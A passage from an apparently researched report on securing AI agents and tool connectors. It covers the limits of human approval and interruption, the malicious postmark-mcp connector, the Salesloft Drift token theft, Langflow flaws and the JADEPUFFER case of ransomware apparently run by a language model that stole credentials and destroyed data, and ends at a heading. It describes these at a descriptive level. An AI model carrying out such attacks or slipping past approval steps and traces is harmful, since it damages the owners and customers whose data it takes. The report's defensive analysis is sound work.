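The interruption figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because most interruptions were ordinary steering. When Anthropic examined the reasons, the most common was to add missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions people noticed too late.

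Programmers can also rely on watching an agent and interrupting it because they can undo so much of the work. If an agent spoils a file, the programmer can restore yesterday's version and lose only a few minutes. An email can't be recalled once the agent makes the call to send it, and it is gone before anyone could read it on the screen, so a person who relies on interrupting has in effect approved the email in advance. Gmail's "Undo Send" doesn't help because it holds back messages sent from Gmail's own screens, and an agent normally uses the programming interface.

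The speed of agents makes this worse. *Where the check lives* describes an incident at the research group Epoch AI, in which 40 agents with an impossible task made 36,411 calls to a decoy service in three hours. That is more than three calls a second, too fast for even an experienced person to follow by eye.

Digital Applied proposes that an agent act without asking only when its owner can undo the result. The February study gives some reason to think owners could keep up with the questions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask eight times in 1,000 calls, and its owner might read all eight questions. But a model estimated the share, and about half of the calls were for software engineering. An assistant that answers email all day would ask far more often, and its owner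 would soon be approving requests without reading them, as the testers did.

For email, it is usually better to make the agent's actions reversible. The agent can save drafts for its owner to send in one sitting, or the software can hold each message for ten minutes and show the queue on the owner's phone. The agent can be allowed to move messages to the trash but not to erase them permanently. The owner can then watch and interrupt the agent much as they would with code, and needs to approve individually only the actions that still can't be undone, such as payments.

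The design of the question matters too. Digital Applied cites a 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. Users of the two browsers may have differed, but Firefox also made it harder to continue. For an inbox, a question such as "Move 312 emails to the trash, including 14 from your bank?" would probably get more attention than the twentieth request to run a command.

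## Third-party connectors that failed their users: postmark-mcp and Salesloft Drift

Even a well-written approval prompt before each action describes only what the model has requested. The connector may do more than that, as the email connector postmark-mcp did in 2025. Somebody may also steal the connector's credentials and use them without any model, as happened the same year with Drift, a website chatbot from the software company Salesloft.

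### postmark-mcp: a hidden copy of every email

Companies use Postmark to send automated emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published the code for a Postmark MCP server on GitHub. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The name was free because Postmark had not published its server there.

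According to The Hacker News (2025), the upload took place on 15 September 2025. The first 15 versions worked like the original. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The security company Koi, whose software had flagged the change, linked the address to the developer. Koi published its findings on 25 September, and early the next day OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database, listed the package as malicious.

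All 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, which doesn't fit well with Koi's description of a tool that developers had come to trust as part of their daily work. Users probably trusted the familiar name and the working code more than any long track record.

#### How many people it affected

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. These figures are compatible, since the package was on npm for less than two weeks, but they don't show how many people used it. One person can download a package several times, automated systems also download packages, and some of the downloads may have been of the harmless versions.

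Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000. Koi presents this as a guess, and it is a loose one, because Koi had no measurement to support the 20% and counted each active download as a separate organisation. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, another security company's record of the package, lists no packages that depended on it, so probably few people received it as a hidden part of other software.

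Even a few users could have lost a lot, though, because anyone who reads a password-reset email in time may be able to take over the account.

#### What the agent and the user could see

Suppose the lamp shop had used postmark-mcp to email its customer about the refund. The agent would have written the customer's address, a subject and a message. If the shop required approval for emails, a manager would have seen all three and found nothing wrong. The connector would then have added the hidden recipient, sent the email through Postmark and reported success.

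The trace in Langflow would have contained the same address, subject and message, followed by the report of success. The customer couldn't have noticed either, because recipients don't see blind copies. The evidence was in the email logs, but few people had a reason to look there until Koi warned users to search them for the outside address.

An approval step would have helped earlier, before the shop installed the new version. A programmer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have had one new line to read. But many users had set their software to fetch the latest version automatically, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes as common practice. These users began leaking email without changing anything themselves.

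#### Who repaired it

Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't answer but deleted the package from npm, which stopped new downloads but left installed copies running. Each user still had to learn of the problem, remove the connector, and replace any passwords or keys that had been sent by email.

Postmark published a warning with the same advice and stated that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package". It also told customers not to use any package under its name unless its official documentation lists it. Following that rule would have protected everyone who installed postmark-mcp, and it takes less skill than reading code.

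This harmed both the users and the people they wrote to. A customer waiting for a receipt had not chosen the connector and might never learn that a stranger had a copy of the message.

Impersonation has continued since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database in June 2026. It sent out the name of the user's computer as soon as it was installed, so even a careful review of later updates would have come too late.

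### Salesloft Drift: valid credentials in the wrong hands

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It passes the information it collects to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do this, Drift held an OAuth token for each client company's Salesforce account. CyberScoop counted 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to.

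Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings. Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens, which let them request data directly from Salesforce. Drift's language model played no part in the theft, and the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

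Google's threat intelligence group dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The group concludes that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. They searched the stolen text for keys and passwords, which customers often paste into support requests.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The number that lost data is smaller, because the attackers also tried tokens that didn't work. According to a later CyberScoop article, *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had by then said publicly that the attacks had involved them, including more than 20 security companies. These companies may be unrepresentative, since security companies have more reason than most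 to publish an account.

#### How it looked in Cloudflare's records

The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support. Its investigators reconstructed the following events from logs:

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the Drift integration's credential and listed the kinds of data there |
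| 13th, 19:33 | Ran a broad query on support cases |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked how much data the system would release |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a new network address and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide it |

To Salesforce, each login appeared to come from Drift, which had permission to connect, but a few details didn't fit. The requests came from two network addresses that Drift didn't use. (Google's list for the whole campaign also includes addresses on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.) Some of the attackers' software gave its name as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The attackers also exported every support case at once, which a chatbot has little reason to do.

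Investigators could therefore use the logs to explain the theft afterwards, even though the attacker had tried to remove the main evidence. But nobody acted on the logs in time to prevent it. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export.

#### Who announced it, and when

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. That day, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, its notice didn't mention the stolen tokens. Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so an administrator who reconnected at once gave Drift a new token before the intrusion was over. Salesloft has said it saw no ongoing malicious activity at the time, but customers should have had the chance to weigh the risk themselves.

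Salesloft also said at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had used other Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel the key themselves in that service. A company without a list of its connections would have had trouble doing this quickly. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites, and brought it back on 16 September.

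Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce account, not just Drift, and issued new credentials, which it now replaces weekly. It also searched the stolen text and found 104 keys to its services. It found no sign that they had been misused, but replaced them. On 2 September it notified its affected customers, who had to check what else they had pasted into support requests.

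Cloudflare apologised and wrote that it was responsible for its choice of tools. Its customers could at least complain to a company they knew, but an apology doesn't settle what a connector's maker legally owes.

#### One token refused, another still active

Okta, which sells sign-in software, was also a target. Its *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attackers tried to access the company's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. They failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses.

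Drift made this possible by publishing the addresses it used, but most customers hadn't set up the restriction. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the work is manual and can take days or weeks of testing. Many services don't offer the setting.

The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but its token was still active. Zscaler planned to retire the token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still depended on it, but the attackers used it first. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the data theft had ended, and Zscaler revoked the token immediately.

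Bradbury would prefer tokens that work only for the software that requested them. In this design, called DPoP, the software has to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. But the attackers had been inside Drift's cloud systems. If they had also taken the key, or sent their requests from Drift's own servers, DPoP and address restrictions might not have stopped them.

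### Which controls would have helped

The table compares the two cases, assuming that people used each control properly.

| Control | postmark-mcp | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action by the agent | No help, because the connector added the recipient afterwards | No help, because the attackers didn't go through the chatbot |
| A person reviews each new version | Would probably have caught the added line | No help, because the attackers used tokens, not a bad update |
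| The connector gets fewer permissions | Little help, because it needed permission to send email | Could have kept support cases out of reach |
| The service accepts only approved network addresses | No help, because the requests came from the user's own system | Stopped the attempt on Okta |
| Approval for bulk exports | No help, because the emails went out one at a time | Could have stopped the largest theft at Cloudflare |
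| The agent's trace | No sign of the hidden copy | No sign of the attackers' requests |
| The connected service's own log | Could show the extra recipient | Showed the logins, queries and export |

The trace, which was the best record of the double refund, would not have helped in either case, because it records what the agent requested and what the connector reported. What the connected service received is in that service's own log, so a shop that wants to catch a dishonest connector should compare the two records from time to time. For email, a simple program could list every message whose recipients in the email log differ from those in the agent's request.

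The hidden copies from postmark-mcp went out through Postmark like the rest of the mail, so limiting which websites the connector could contact wouldn't have stopped them. The email service could have refused blind copies to unknown addresses, using a rule the connector couldn't change.

For a connector like Drift, the most useful step is to limit what the token can do before anyone steals it. A chatbot that only passes on new enquiries probably doesn't need to read old support cases. Limiting permissions is also the most useful step for tokens stored in Langflow, which an attacker could misuse after taking over the server.

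### Connectors that change after installation

Honest connectors change too, so a change alone is a poor alarm. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official MCP registry, a public list of servers that client applications can look up. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

- 51.1% had changed the description, packages or network addresses they advertised.
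- 40.6% had made a silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved to a different host while keeping their name.

A move to another host could mean that someone else now runs the server, or only that the developer found a cheaper hosting company. The protocol doesn't notify existing users of the change. Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security warning from an automated scanner. That link is suggestive at best, because only 56% of the scanner's warnings were correct in a hand-checked sample.

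The registry would not have revealed the change in postmark-mcp, because its records don't include the definitions of a server's tools or the code behind them. A client that stored the definitions and asked for approval again whenever they changed would catch more, but the hidden copy required no new definition because the tool still sent email as described.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found slower change than Kraishan's figures might suggest. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% had a new description. (Kraishan counted changes over a server's whole history and left out servers with a single version.)

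Bharti also tested whether a reviewer could save time by rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past. This would have found about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, or about 10% once new servers were included. Rechecking each description whenever it changes and reviewing the full list periodically works better. Even that covers only the text in the registry, and a server's behavior can change while its text stays the same.

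Somebody who installs a package can stay on a version they have checked, but the operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time, and every user gets the new version on their next call. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) counted 49,562 records in the registry on 24 October, of which 31,326 were active and had a usable remote address.

### What directories check

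The official registry mainly checks names. A publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain at the start of a server's name. An impostor couldn't publish under Postmark's domain, but could still put "postmark" after their own account name. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning to package libraries such as npm and to other directories that reuse the entries. Kraishan found that the signed releases and automated checks for malicious code that older package libraries have developed were largely absent.

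Anthropic and OpenAI review connectors before listing them in their directories, but both also let users add a server by its address without review. n8n also reviews only some of its community nodes, which are connectors that outside developers publish through npm, and labels those it has reviewed as verified. People who run n8n themselves can also install unverified nodes, which n8n warns have full access to the machine.

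A review before listing might have stopped postmark-mcp if the reviewer had asked Postmark whether the package was genuine. A reviewer who checked only the code would have approved the first 15 versions. To catch the change in version 1.0.16, the directory would have had to review that version too, before users received it.

Even a thorough review of the Drift connector would have missed the main risk, which was how Salesloft protected its customers' tokens. Companies ask vendors about this, usually with a questionnaire. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire and probably hundreds or thousands of others.

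Companies that run app directories and connected services can respond faster than individual users once they know of a problem. Salesforce removed Drift from its app directory on 20 August and blocked the connection on 28 August. The block did more for existing customers, because a company that has already connected an app no longer needs the directory. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reported that Salesforce restored Salesloft's other products on 7 September but kept Drift disabled.

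## Attacks on Langflow servers, 2025 and 2026

Salesloft lost so many companies' tokens at once because it stored them together. A Langflow server also stores tokens and other credentials, though usually for one organisation. The same machine can also hold the flows and the controls on them, including the approval steps, traces and audit log.

An attacker who took control of the lamp shop's server could copy the token for the payments company and issue refunds without running settle_order. They could also remove the approval step, connect its Reject branch to the refund, or delete the traces. The audit log is append-only within Langflow, but an attacker could change it with other software. Moving the database to another machine offers limited protection, because the Langflow server still needs the database password.

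### Why one flaw can expose the whole server

If Langflow doesn't offer a step that a builder needs, the builder can write it in Python and the server will run it. A single mistake in checking who may submit code can therefore give a stranger control of the server.

The first widely exploited flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was a mistake of this kind. (CVE is a public numbering system for software flaws.) Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) locates it in the function that checks whether a user's code is valid. That function could also run the code, and it didn't require a login. Recorded Future, a security company, says no sandbox limited what the code could do. Langflow fixed the function in version 1.3.0, but other parts of the program also run code. Intruder reproduces a researcher's post saying that a 2026 flaw led to the same kind of code execution by a different route.

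Automatic sign-in is convenient for trying Langflow on a laptop, but it made such mistakes more dangerous on servers that strangers could reach. Version 1.12.8 still had it on by default, despite a warning in its code that it "should only be used in development environments". Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, as a chain leading from automatic sign-in to full control of the server.

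Attackers have also targeted Flowise, a tool similar to Langflow. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy Flowise server, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

### The main flaws and their exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list and often adds flaws sooner. The table lists the main Langflow cases.

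| Flaw | What it allowed | Reported exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A stranger could run code on the server | On VulnCheck's list in April 2025 and CISA's on 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | A malicious website could act through the session of a signed-in user who visited it | On VulnCheck's list in January 2026 and CISA's on 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | A stranger could run code by combining several weaknesses | On both lists on 4 August 2026 |
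| CVE-2026-33497 | A stranger could read files, including the key that signs Langflow's login tokens | On VulnCheck's list on 11 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | A stranger could run code with full rights over the system | Attacks recorded from 30 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | A stranger could bypass authentication | None reported by 3 November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | A stranger could run code on the server | None reported by 3 November 2026 |

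Attackers' interest in Langflow grew quickly in 2026. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a VulnCheck article by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, counts one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and eleven more by August. After that count, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported the exploitation of another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September.

These reports show what attackers tried, but not how many organisations they harmed. VulnCheck gets much of its evidence from decoys, which are real, vulnerable Langflow servers that it runs to watch attackers. It recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts against these decoys using just three of the flaws. For CVE-2026-0768, The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports 360 detections in about two days, all on decoys in the United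 Kingdom. VulnCheck also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still reachable from the internet.

Attackers using CVE-2026-0768 looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys, the Langflow administrator's name, and the file with Langflow's secret key. Langflow uses that key to encrypt stored credentials, so encryption offers little protection when an attacker can copy both the database and the key.

Reiter and colleagues describe in detail two attacks in which intruders used the same product very differently. One attacker got into a decoy eight days after VulnCheck had set it up with automatic sign-in on. Ten days later, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. Another attacker used a different decoy to mine cryptocurrency and, on 10 June, switched off the machine's audit service. Two weeks later, that attacker installed more malware. Reiter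 and colleagues could still date the installation, so they evidently had some record that the attacker hadn't disabled.

### JADEPUFFER: ransomware that an agent apparently ran

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The attacker, which Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, got in through the vulnerability CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after Langflow published a fix.

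The attacker searched the Langflow server for keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied credentials, API keys and user records from Langflow's database, and set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

The software then attacked another machine, possibly belonging to another organisation, which held a production database and the settings for other programs. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying.

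According to a comment in the attacker's code, the deleted data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. Sysdig also doesn't know where the attacker got the password for the second machine, so it may not have come from the Langflow theft. Clark mentions a "jail" and "planted" text on the Langflow server, which suggests that the server was a decoy. If so, the credentials taken from it were probably worthless, and the real damage was on the second machine.

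#### How strong the evidence for AI is

The attacker sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why it had chosen a target or a step. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, but language models often do.

The attacker's corrections are better evidence. When a login with a newly created account failed, the attacker sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later that deleted the account, fixed the likely cause of the failure and created the account again. Other corrections also fitted the particular error. The attacker also acted on ordinary written text that a simple scanner would not have understood, and did so in sessions weeks apart.

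The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoins, and the attacker may have chosen it.

The evidence is strong that a model wrote the code and responded to the results, but weaker that nobody supervised the model. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or settings, and a person approving each command in a coding agent could probably have kept up with a 31-second repair. Somebody may also have chosen the second machine and supplied its password.

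According to the software company ManageEngine, Sysdig reported on 20 July that JADEPUFFER had returned to the same Langflow server, this time with a program designed to destroy AI models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search.

### Microsoft's report and the link to Langflow

The second case involves ARTEX, an AI-powered tool for testing a network's defences. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations that owned them. According to one post that Intruder reproduces, five minutes passed between a GitHub search and the theft of keys from a Microsoft cloud vault.

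Microsoft's follow-up on 25 November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), named six groups that had abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon. Microsoft says they used it to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords.

VulnCheck made the connection to Langflow. According to the posts on Intruder's page, an attacker using a network address from Microsoft's report broke into a VulnCheck decoy through CVE-2025-3248. The attacker looked for stored AI and cloud keys and found a way to decrypt them.

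The use of AI in the GitHub campaign is fairly well established, since Microsoft identified the tool. The evidence for the Langflow link is much weaker, because several people or programs can use one network address. The matching address therefore doesn't show that an agent broke into the decoy. No real company lost its keys in that break-in.

### IBM's response and version 1.13

IBM receives reports of flaws in Langflow and publishes the fixes. On 24 August, it disclosed three more ways to run code on a Langflow server. One let a signed-in user bypass the setting that disables custom components. An operator might have relied on that setting to keep users' code off the server.

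The bulletin of 28 October covered the last two flaws in the table and two that attackers needed an account to exploit. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and that IBM offered no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, the first version with the fixes, so an operator who had just installed the newest 1.12 release was still exposed.

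IBM connects one of the flaws to listing tools over MCP and describes another as an incomplete fix to a control on automatic sign-in. A public testing program already uses the authentication flaw to list a server's tools without logging in, but it doesn't run code. On the lamp shop's server, it would presumably show settle_order and its description. IBM's bulletin doesn't make clear whether turning off automatic sign-in protects an older server.

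Version 1.13 fixes these flaws and adds tools for managing users, teams and roles. These tools, the required password and the optional audit log make it easier to control who does what. But version 1.13 doesn't separate the credentials and records from the server, so the next serious flaw could expose them again.

An operator who hasn't upgraded should do these things in order:

1. Back up the database, the secret key and the uploaded files.
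2. If the server uses automatic sign-in, prepare the existing account for a password.
3. Install version 1.13.0 or later. If signing in then fails, follow Langflow's recovery steps, because reinstalling can permanently delete flows.
4. If strangers could reach the old server, replace the keys and tokens stored on it, as the German technology site KIberblick advises.

Operators can easily forget to replace the signing key after an upgrade because the server looks repaired, but the upgrade doesn't invalidate a stolen key. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) recorded 275 network addresses trying to exploit that flaw in late August, and advises operators to upgrade first and then replace the key. If they replace the key before upgrading, the new one could be stolen too.

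The backup can also contain an attacker's changes. Langflow 1.13 offers a guided migration to a new server, but the migration copies flows and users along with everything else. After a break-in, the developer should compare the flows with copies made beforehand and check every administrator account.

### The case for running the server yourself

Despite these attacks, a hosted service isn't necessarily safer. A company that runs Langflow itself can put the server on a private network, where strangers on the internet can't reach it directly. It can also keep full traces for as long as it needs them, examine the machine after an incident and cut its connection immediately. Drift's customers depended on Salesloft for much of this, and some waited days to learn they were affected.

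The advantage of self-hosting depends on somebody maintaining the server. A hosting company can install a fix for all its customers at once, whereas each operator of a Langflow server has to notice the security bulletin and upgrade. Attackers were still using a flaw from 2025 in the autumn of 2026, and many of them evidently expected to find servers that nobody had upgraded. A company with a capable administrator can reasonably host Langflow itself. A small company without one would probably be safer with a hosted workflow tool, though it would see less of what happened.

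### Safeguards outside the server

A safeguard can survive the takeover of the Langflow server only if the attacker can't change it from there. The lamp shop could move the most important ones:

| Purpose | Safeguard on the Langflow server | Safeguard elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a refund | Human Input or tool approval | A separate program that holds the refund token and checks for the manager's approval |
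| Limiting refunds | The Policies component | A limit in that program or at the payments company |
| Keeping records | Traces and the audit log | Copies on a machine where Langflow can add entries but not delete them |
| Limiting connections | Langflow's own settings | A firewall that allows only the services the shop uses |
| Stopping refunds | Turning off the flow | Cancelling the token at the payments company |

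The separate program must receive the manager's decision directly. If Langflow passes it on, an attacker on the server can send a false approval. The program also needs its own machine and administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't give an attacker access to both Langflow and the program.

Clark recommends keeping keys in a secrets manager, a program that stores them and provides them on request, rather than on a server reachable from the web. This prevents an attacker from copying every key at once if the Langflow server can request only the few it needs. The attacker can still request those few, so the limits at the payments company are still necessary.

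Copied logs have a similar weakness. After a takeover, the attacker can send false entries to the second machine but can't remove the earlier ones, which may show how the break-in began. The copying has to be continuous, because a nightly copy would miss anything the attacker deleted during the day.

A firewall might have stopped much of the JADEPUFFER attack, since the Langflow server had to contact both the attacker's machine and an outside database. It would be less useful against false refunds, because the shop has to allow connections to the payments company.

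## Records that follow an action from one company's software to another's

Even perfect logs at the lamp shop would show only the shop's part of a refund. The shop could match Langflow's trace with the payments company's records only by time and amount, because neither referred to the other. Researchers and software makers have proposed ways to connect such records. In most of these proposals, each program passes on an identifier for the task, a credential that shows who is behind the task, or both.

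### From a 2024 proposal to current products

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that governing agents requires knowing who uses them, where, how and why. They assessed three ways to find out, and products now include parts of each.

| Measure | The idea in 2024 | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | A label on each request shows that an agent sent it, and perhaps which agent and for whom | MCP clients should name their software, but not the person using it |
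| Real-time monitoring | A program checks actions as they happen and can block them | Auto mode in Claude Code |
| Activity logs | Companies keep an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation | Langflow's traces, OpenAI's log of app calls for enterprise customers |

Monitoring and logs are more developed than identifiers, probably because a company can build them on its own. An identifier is useful only if the company that receives it can read it and has reason to trust it.

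Chan and colleagues focused on companies that run agents as a service, because they can already see all of an agent's inputs and outputs. People can also run agents on their own machines, as many Langflow users do, and someone planning a fraud would leave the identifier out. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could refuse requests from agents that don't identify themselves properly, and that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments. They present these measures as options for further study and don't call for their immediate use.

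### How a distributed trace works

A distributed trace combines spans from several programs, often at different companies. For settle_order, it would work like this:

1. The clerk's client creates a random trace ID and starts a span with its own ID.
2. When the client calls settle_order, it sends both IDs with the call.
3. Langflow starts a new span under the same trace ID and records the client's span as its parent.
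4. When the flow's agent requests a refund, Langflow sends the payments company the same trace ID, with the ID of Langflow's current span as the new parent.
5. The payments company's server starts its own span under that parent.

Anyone who has all the spans can then arrange them by parent, so that each step appears inside the step that caused it.

A finalized Model Context Protocol document reserves a place for these IDs in each request. In the protocol's weather example, the value is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`. The first two digits are the format version, the long string is the trace ID, and the shorter string is the caller's span ID. The last two digits show that the caller is recording this trace.

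If a program doesn't pass the value on, the next program starts a new trace, and nobody gets an error message. This is still common. According to Langfuse, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and a developer has to link them. Newer libraries handle more of this automatically. Version 2 of the official MCP package for Python passes the value on by itself, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents that had to patch the internals of version 1 to read the value on the server side. The official Ruby library delivers the value unchanged, but the developer has to connect it to tracing software, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Whether a trace covers the whole chain can therefore depend on which library version is used by a company the user has never heard of.

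Each company's spans normally stay in its own monitoring system, and a shared ID also doesn't give other companies access to them. But the shop can use the ID to ask the payments company for everything recorded under it, instead of asking for any refunds of about 80 dollars on a particular afternoon.

### A refund with one span missing

Suppose the payments company hands slow requests to a background queue, and the queue drops the trace ID. After the customer complains, the company gives the shop all its spans for the trace. The result might look like this, with the model calls left out:

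```
invoke_agent assistant            Client       0-44 s   ok
  execute_tool settle_order       Client       2-43 s   ok
    invoke_agent order_agent      Langflow     2-43 s   ok
      execute_tool find_order     Langflow     4-5 s    ok
      execute_tool issue_refund   Langflow     6-36 s   timeout
        [missing: first refund of 80 dollars]
      execute_tool issue_refund   Langflow    37-39 s   ok
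        refund 80 dollars         Payments    37-38 s   ok
      execute_tool find_order     Langflow    40-41 s   ok
      execute_tool send_email     Langflow    42-43 s   ok
```

The payments company paid twice, but its records list the first payment under a different trace ID. Without the line in brackets, which a real trace wouldn't contain, this looks like a correct run in which one request failed, the agent tried again, and the company paid once. An incomplete trace can mislead an investigator more than two separate logs would, because it looks complete.

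The shop should therefore also ask for every payment on order 4182, whatever its trace ID. An order number is more likely than a technical identifier to stay with the record through queues, retries and weekend delays. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system built around this idea, in which one task ID links the sender's authority, the program that did the work, any approval and the result. The evidence is thin because it comes from a company's draft paper on its own product, with 28 artificial runs. But a small shop can get much of the benefit by including the order number in every tool call.

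### OpenTelemetry's common vocabulary

The names `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines fields for an agent's name, ID and version, the model requested and any error. Traces include the model's instructions and messages only if somebody turns that option on. A default trace may therefore show a model's decision to issue a refund but not the text it received beforehand.

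The conventions still have "Development" status, which means they can change. According to a history of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026), the first ones for MCP appeared in version 1.39, and a separate operation for running a workflow appeared in version 1.41. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

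Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry asks the makers of older tracing software to keep sending the old names by default. When two companies combine their traces, a search for one name can therefore miss the records that use the other. It still seems reasonable to adopt the conventions now, because a company can rename a field later but can't recover a trace it never kept.

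Langflow's export, with its one entry per flow run, would supply only the `order_agent` line in the sample.

### A credential that names the person and the agent

Any program can copy a trace ID into a request, so the ID does not prove who sent the request. The payments company relies on the shop's token for that proof, but the token does not identify the clerk or the agent.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to add both names. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard based on it:

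1. The clerk signs in with an identity provider, which issues the usual token about the clerk.
2. The clerk registers the agent, which gets a token with its own ID and possibly a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The clerk signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the first two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the payments company, which verifies them before it acts.

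The delegation token might let the agent refund up to 100 dollars on the clerk's behalf until six o'clock. The payments company could then refuse an 800-dollar refund without relying on Langflow, and the shop could withdraw one clerk's permission without affecting the other clerks. Two 80-dollar refunds on the same order would still go through unless the token also limited the agent to one refund per order.

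South and colleagues propose writing these limits by having a model translate the user's instructions once into formal rules about particular files, databases or tools. The user then reviews the rules and ordinary software enforces them, so the system doesn't rely on a model to interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" each time the agent acts. In their example, an agent may read and write a project's folders but not the financial ones. This resembles Langflow's Policies component, and both depend on careful review. The paper leaves testing such translations to future work.

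#### What the Model Context Protocol and NIST add

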